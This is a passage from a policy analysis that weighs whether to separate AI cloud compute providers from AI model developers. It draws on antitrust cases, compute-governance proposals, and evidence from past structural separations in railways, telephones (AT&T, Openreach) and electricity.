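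In an interview for *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup* (Hendrix, 2026), Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute called the judges' decisions cowardice. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust enforcer now at Princeton, thought the government had not brought enough engineers to challenge Google's claim that it couldn't separate its systems. He said a company that advertises how well Gemini rewrites code should find separation easier than it admits. If he is right, the cost of separating software is falling quickly, and a ruling based on how hard it was in 2025 may be out of date by 2028.

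These cases show that a court can impose detailed conduct rules under existing law and appoint someone to enforce them. But the Justice Department sued over advertising in January 2023 and got its remedy three years and eight months later, with an appeal still to come. At its recent pace, AI computing capacity would grow about 80-fold in that time. No American court has yet found that a compute provider holds an illegal monopoly, so a similar case would have to start from the beginning.

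Congress could separate businesses by statute without proof that anyone broke the law, so it would not have to meet the causal test that the government failed. Separation would still be difficult in practice. Google's advertising case involved two products that the company had combined into one platform in 2018, whereas AWS listed 356 products when Ramzanali counted them. His bill would give Amazon a year to complete the separation.

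### Whether a few large providers make AI easier to oversee

Safety researchers Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and model developers, much as airlines check passengers and banks report suspicious payments. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses very large amounts of compute, verify customers and cut off those who break the law. They could probably use billing records and basic technical data to distinguish a large training run from inference and estimate its size. They couldn't tell what data a customer had trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data.

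The scheme is practical because only a few companies can supply compute on the scale that frontier models need. Heim and colleagues expect their rules to have a limited effect on competition, since the rules would apply only to the largest providers and to customers running workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They don't argue that concentration is good for safety or that governments should leave the large providers alone.

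Vertical separation would barely change the number of companies a regulator had to watch, because splitting Amazon, Microsoft and Google from their clouds would still leave three large clouds. Oversight would become harder if Congress divided AWS itself into several competing clouds, which Ramzanali does not propose.

Separate ownership might even make oversight more reliable. When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, it is both provider and customer, so in any report to the government it would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer should not be able to avoid the rules by classifying its use as internal. After a split, a second company would have a record of anything the developer trained on rented machines. That company would still have a reason to overlook violations if the developer were one of its biggest customers. And a developer with a private cloud, like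 Meta, would have no outside supplier.

Giving compute providers an enforcement role could also harm competition if they develop their own models. A provider legally required to examine its customers' workloads would learn when a rival was training a new model. If it could also cut off customers on safety grounds, it could use that power against competitors, and the regulator would have to judge whether the safety concern was genuine.

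Ramzanali's bill would require cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers, following a rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, but would drop that rule's requirement to report the training of large models. It would therefore not create the reporting that Heim and colleagues have in mind. Civil society groups had objected that the requirement was impractical and did not address proven risks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, which Heim and colleagues had used as their case study.

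Vipra and Myers West expected separation to make developers more careful, because they believed that competition between integrated cloud companies was pushing them to release AI products before testing them properly. That looks doubtful now that OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which belongs to a cloud company, are among the companies setting the pace of releases. A developer that has lost a rich parent company also needs revenue sooner, and might test less. Vipra and Myers West also expected a split to make clear which company was responsible for what, which is plausible because two separate companies need a written contract that divides their duties.

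## What separation did in railways, telephones and electricity

Congress would have precedents for barring a supplier from competing with its customers. Governments have split railways from coal mines, telephone networks from equipment makers, and power lines from power stations. Economists have measured how some of these splits affected prices, costs, investment or inventions. The results are mixed, and they seem to depend on how thoroughly the integrated company had shut out rivals and how closely the separated businesses had to work together.

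### American railways and their coal

In the early 1900s several American railways owned coal mines and competed with independent mines that shipped on the same lines. The railways had to publish their freight rates, but a railway with coal to sell could avoid charging them in full. *Carriers, Courts, and the Commodities Clause* (LeDuc, 1965) describes how the Chesapeake & Ohio agreed to sell coal to another railway for less than the coal's cost at the mine plus the published freight rate. An independent mine that paid the published rate could not match that price. The courts treated the shortfall as an illegal rebate.

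In 1906 Congress tried to remove the motive through the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act. From 1 May 1908, the clause barred railways from carrying across state lines any goods that they had produced or owned, or in which they had "any interest, direct or indirect". It exempted timber and anything a railway needed for its own operations. The government then sued the main carriers of anthracite, a hard coal used for heating. Their lines carried about four-fifths of the country's anthracite output, and they or their subsidiaries had mined 70–75% of that, so they controlled 56–60% of production.

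The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the clause in 1909 but interpreted it narrowly. A railway could still carry coal from a genuine mining company whose shares it owned, because a shareholder does not legally own a company's goods. It could also carry coal from its own mines if it sold the coal in good faith before loading it. One newspaper ran the headline *Railroads Cannot Haul Coal to Market From Their Own Coal Mines* and added that the Court had opened "a Big Hole in the Law".

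The Delaware, Lackawanna & Western Railroad set up a coal company with the same shareholders and officers as its own and sold it the coal at the mine. In *United States v. Delaware, Lackawanna & W. R. Co.* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court objected to the contract between the two companies but, as LeDuc notes, not to their common shareholders. The main limit on such arrangements came from the Court's earlier decision in *United States v. Lehigh Valley Railroad Company* (1911), which stopped a railway from running its coal company as if the two were one business. The Pennsylvania Railroad sold its anthracite mines in 1917. The Lehigh Valley fought on until 1920, and a court approved its plan to split off its coal business in 1923, 15 years after the ban took effect.

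Steel companies used a parent company that owned both the railway and the steelworks. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this arrangement for U.S. Steel in 1936 and for Bethlehem Steel in 1948, in *United States v. South Buffalo Ry. Co*. The majority in 1948 admitted that it might have decided differently had the question been new, but a Senate committee had considered extending the clause to affiliates and dropped the idea as "far too drastic". Four of the nine judges dissented, arguing that the profits of both businesses went to the same parent and that the committee had really objected to covering ships, pipelines and lorries.

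Finding a buyer can also be hard. The South Buffalo Railway earned 70% of its revenue from Bethlehem's steelworks, and the majority doubted that an independent owner would want it. A cloud company split off from Google might have a similar problem if most of its machines served Google.

These court cases show how companies avoided the ban, but not whether independent mines ever got better rates. Enforcement was also weak, because the railway regulator left it to the Attorney General and refused to hear private complaints. Ramzanali's sample bill closes both gaps by covering parent companies and letting injured developers sue.

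### The 1956 limit on AT&T

The Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T, ran most of America's telephone network. Its manufacturing company, Western Electric, made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment, and Bell's local companies bought from it. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to split off Western Electric, but the Defense Department, which relied on Bell's research, lobbied to keep the group together. A 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but required AT&T to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and barred it from any business other than telecommunications.

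Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured whether more inventors then built on Bell's patents. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other companies that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year on average, 17% more than the expected 0.115.

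Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had agreements with Bell covering its patents, did not cite those patents more than before. This makes it unlikely that a general surge of interest in Bell's fields caused the increase.

None of the increase came in telecommunications, the market at issue in the lawsuit. A new equipment maker could use Bell's inventions but had almost nobody to sell to, because Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. The later journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), reports the same pattern. A rule that made Google license its TPU designs would probably also do little for rival chipmakers if Google's own teams remained the main buyers of such chips.

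The effect of the ban on other businesses is harder to determine. Start-ups outside telecommunications got free use of Bell's patents and also knew that Bell could not compete with them, and either could have encouraged them. Bell did not cut its research much, but shifted more of it towards telephones.

### The 1984 break-up

By the 1970s AT&T's local companies provided more than 85% of local telephone service. Rival long-distance companies and equipment makers complained that AT&T would not connect them. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and AT&T settled in January 1982. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies known as the Baby Bells. They had to give every long-distance company equal access and could not make equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance service, Western Electric and its research centre, Bell Labs.

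The Baby Bells soon bought more of their equipment from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates the break-up's effect on inventions by comparing 232 narrow fields of technology in which Bell had been active with 6,144 similar fields in which it had not. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other fields from the change in Bell's. If patents rose by 50% in Bell's fields and by 31% in the others, for example, the estimated effect of the break-up would be 19 percentage points.

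The actual estimate was also a 19% increase in patents, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 31%. That is 1,065 extra patents a year from 1982 to 1990, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors. Companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase, and 63% of it came from companies that already held patents. Inventors also tried a wider range of technical approaches.

After the break-up, AT&T and the Baby Bells together filed about 107 fewer patents a year than Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate Bell would have filed without it, a drop of 24%. Their estimate uses a weighted average of patenting at IBM, Kodak and General Electric, which had followed Bell's before 1982. However, the successors produced about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the most cited tenth of their fields.

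The evidence is good for a single historical event, but it has weaknesses. IBM makes up 49% of the comparison for Bell's own patents, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If that freed IBM to patent more, the study overstates the decline in Bell's patenting. Engineers who moved into telephones from neighbouring fields would raise patenting in one group and lower it in the other, which would exaggerate the overall gain. The study also can't separate the effects of the new owners and the equal-access duty. In its favour, research spending in the industry rose too, and the same method shows a 14.9% increase in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

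Long-distance prices also fell after 1984, but over the same period regulators cut the fees that long-distance companies paid to local networks. William Taylor and Lester Taylor argued in 1993 that those cuts explained the fall.

The separation did not last. In 1996 Congress allowed the Baby Bells to apply to sell long-distance service, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T and took its name. In 2002 Robert Crandall and Gregory Sidak opposed a proposal to split the local companies again. In *Is Structural Separation of Incumbent Local Exchange Carriers Necessary for Competition?*, they found no systematic evidence that the local companies discriminated against rivals, and they blamed many of the rivals' failures on poor business strategies.

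### A boundary that kept moving

The FCC wanted to let telephone companies sell computer services but keep them from using their networks against rivals. It took up the problem in three proceedings, the Computer Inquiries, which began in 1966, 1976 and 1985.

In its first Computer Inquiry, the FCC regulated computers that routed messages and left data processing to the market. Under a rule called "maximum separation", a telephone company could process data only through a subsidiary with its own accounts, staff and equipment. When a service did both, the FCC decided case by case which function predominated, as the appeals court explained in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982).

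That line soon blurred, so the second inquiry classified services instead of machines. Basic service meant carrying information unchanged, and enhanced service meant doing anything more with it. AT&T had to sell enhanced services through a separate subsidiary, and rivals could buy basic service on the same terms as that subsidiary. Baumol and Willig argued in *Telephones and Computers* that the two technologies had already merged, with telephones turning into small computers and the network into a giant one, and that the FCC was holding back this change.

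The rules could delay useful services such as voice mail. In 1981 the FCC refused to let AT&T offer stored voice messages from within its network. MIT economist Jerry Hausman estimated in 1997 that voice messaging was worth about $1.27 billion a year to American consumers by 1994, and he blamed regulation for delaying it by about ten years.

In 1986 the FCC's third inquiry replaced the separate-subsidiary requirement with duties to provide equal connections and the accounting rules described earlier. An appeals court rejected the FCC's reasoning on cross-subsidy in 1990 and its reasoning on equal access in 1994, so companies worked under temporary arrangements for years.

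Nobody has cleanly measured whether the accounting rules worked as well as the subsidiaries had. *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) concludes that the three inquiries contributed to the Internet's success. The Free State Foundation (2009), a think tank that favours light regulation, agreed that separation had worked for a considerable time but considered it a mistake for broadband, where it thought telephone companies no longer had the same market power. Neither source had a comparison group to test its claim.

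### Openreach

Britain chose a partial split. In 2005 BT, the former state telephone monopoly, agreed with the regulator Ofcom to put its local network into a division called Openreach, which opened in 2006 with its own managers, brand and staff incentives. BT also accepted equivalence of inputs, so its retail business had to order most network products in the same way as its rivals.

Rivals could rent BT's lines and connect them to their own equipment, an arrangement called unbundling. They rented about 200,000 lines this way at the end of 2005 and more than 5 million three years later. But Ofcom had pushed down the rent shortly before the split, so it is hard to know how much of the growth came from creating Openreach.

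*Unbundling the Incumbent*, by Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven (2015), uses nationwide data to compare areas where rivals had installed their own equipment with areas where they had not. The rivals' entry raised the number of broadband customers only in the early years but continued to improve service quality. Competition from cable, which had its own wires, improved both. These results concern access to the incumbent's lines rather than the separation itself.

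Complaints about service and investment continued. In 2014 Ofcom set minimum standards for repairs and installations. In 2017 it fined BT £42 million because Openreach had misused a contract term to reduce the compensation it owed other telecoms companies for installing business lines late. In 2016 Ofcom concluded that BT could still favour its retail business when it planned the network. BT then agreed to make Openreach a separate company with its own board, although BT still owns it and sets its overall budget.

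Full-fibre broadband reached about 2% of British premises in 2016 and 69% of homes in 2024. The legal separation can't explain all of that growth, because rival builders, tax breaks and Ofcom's promise not to set cost-based caps on fibre prices for at least ten years all contributed. In Spain, where regulators had opened the former monopoly's ducts to rivals without splitting the company, fibre had already reached about 80% of homes by 2019.

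### European railways

EU law has required railways to keep separate accounts for track and trains since 1991. Sweden and Britain went further and gave them different owners. Germany kept both in one group, while France split them in 1997 and put them back together in 2015.

Britain's separation of track from trains went badly at first. A broken rail caused a fatal crash at Hatfield in 2000, and Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, imposed speed limits across the country because it didn't know where else the rails were cracking. It went into administration a year later. But Railtrack had also contracted out its maintenance, so the separation may not be the main reason it failed.

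Comparisons between countries give a better idea of the costs. *Testing for Economies of Scope in European Railways* (Christian Growitsch and Heike Wetzel, 2009) studied 54 companies in 27 countries and found that most railways were more efficient when one company ran both track and trains. *Does Vertical Separation Reduce Cost?* (Fumitoshi Mizutani and Shuji Uranishi, 2013) found that separation lowered costs on quiet networks and raised them on busy ones, probably because trains and repair crews compete for the same hours on crowded track.

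Guido Friebel, Marc Ivaldi and Catherine Vibes (2010) found in *Railway (De)Regulation* that European reforms improved efficiency when governments introduced them one at a time, but not when they introduced several at once. Countries chose their own reforms, however, and a government with a struggling railway may have been more likely to restructure it.

### Electricity

Power stations can compete, but it rarely makes sense to build two sets of wires. A company that owns both power stations and wires can delay a rival's connection, or avoid building lines that would bring in cheaper power. In 2009 the EU therefore told its members to separate the ownership of high-voltage lines from power generation, or to choose a weaker arrangement that limited the owner's influence over the lines.

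Klaus Gugler, Margarethe Rammerstorfer and Stephan Schmitt (2013) studied 16 European countries in *Ownership Unbundling and Investment in Electricity Markets* and found that ownership separation increased competition but reduced investment. Lower investment is not necessarily a loss, because a regulated company may have built more than it needed. In *Vertical Disintegration in the European Electricity Sector* (2017), Gugler, Mario Liebensteiner and Schmitt estimated that owning both generation and transmission saved a medium-sized company about 14% of its costs and a large one more than 20%. Customers of a medium-sized company therefore gain from separation only if competition cuts profits and waste by more than the lost 14% saving.

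In 1998, New Zealand forced its local electricity network companies to give up either their wires or their generation and retail businesses. Paul Nillesen and Michael Pollitt (2011), in *Ownership Unbundling in Electricity Distribution*, found that this lowered costs and improved service but did not create the competition the government wanted. In the United States, John Kwoka, Pollitt and Sanem Sergici (2010) studied 73 distribution companies in *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution*. Companies that states had forced to sell power stations became less efficient at running their wires, while those that sold voluntarily did not.

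Phenomenal World reports that households in deregulated American states pay 6% more for electricity than those elsewhere. But many of those states opened their markets because prices were already high, so the gap is weak evidence of the reform's effect. The article also quotes a Berkeley review by Severin Borenstein and James Bushnell that called restructuring a disappointment on prices, but the review credits restructuring with significant efficiency gains in power generation.

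### How AI compute compares

In 2001 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended that governments weigh separation against conduct rules industry by industry, considering the effects on competition, the cost of the transition and the benefits of integration.

| | US railways, 1906 | AT&T, 1984 | Power grids | Frontier AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Clear: track and coal | Clear for local lines, blurred by computers | Clear: wires and power stations | Blurred by tools for building on models |
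| Pace of technology | Slow | Slow in local lines, fast in equipment | Slow | Very fast on both sides |
| Investment that relied on integration | Railways funded mines | Bell Labs | Joint planning of lines and stations | Google's chips and models; data centres built partly for in-house use |
| Could rivals duplicate the bottleneck? | Seldom | Not at the time | Rarely | Yes, but slowly and at great cost |
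| Existing regulator | Yes | Yes, federal and state | Yes | None with power over US prices or access |

The boundary is probably the weakest point of the comparison. High Scalability describes how cloud software has already moved from virtual machines to containers and then to "serverless" services, in which the customer no longer manages a server. The FCC had to redraw its boundary within about 15 years, in an industry that changed more slowly. A fixed definition in a statute would soon be outdated, so Congress would need to let an agency update it.

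Rapid technological change also makes a split harder to time. AT&T had almost two years to prepare after its settlement, and its local networks changed little in that time. Ramzanali's bill would give cloud companies 12 months, during which they would also be replacing chips and roughly tripling capacity. But a slower split could be out of date before it was complete, as the Lehigh Valley's 15 years suggest.

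The cost estimates from railways and electricity do not apply directly to AI compute. Trains and power stations have to coordinate with their networks minute by minute, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic already train large models on other companies' machines. But the railway result on busy networks may be relevant. If crowded data centres also need closer coordination, separation would cost the most during a chip shortage, which is also when a provider can shut out rivals at the least expense.

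Schnitzer and Watzinger argue in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) that the case for a break-up depends on whether a company controls an essential facility and whether competitors are ready to enter once it stops excluding them. Compute providers only partly meet the first condition. The three hyperscalers run about six in ten AI data centres, according to Ramzanali, but neoclouds and SpaceX have entered the market. The second condition clearly holds, since strong independent developers already exist. But these developers can already get compute, so a split would open the market less than it did in telephones, where Bell made 92% of its purchases from Western Electric. A 19% rise in inventions is therefore an optimistic benchmark.

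None of these studies tests all of Khan's reasons for separation, because patent counts and cost estimates do not measure resilience or political power.

Governments continued to regulate the bottleneck after every split. The Baby Bells had to offer equal access, and state commissions still set their local prices. Ofcom still controls many of Openreach's charges, and energy regulators still limit what grid owners can earn. No American regulator has that power over compute. If Congress separated AWS from Amazon's models and did nothing else, AWS would lose its reason to favour those models, but it could still charge every developer as much as the market would bear.
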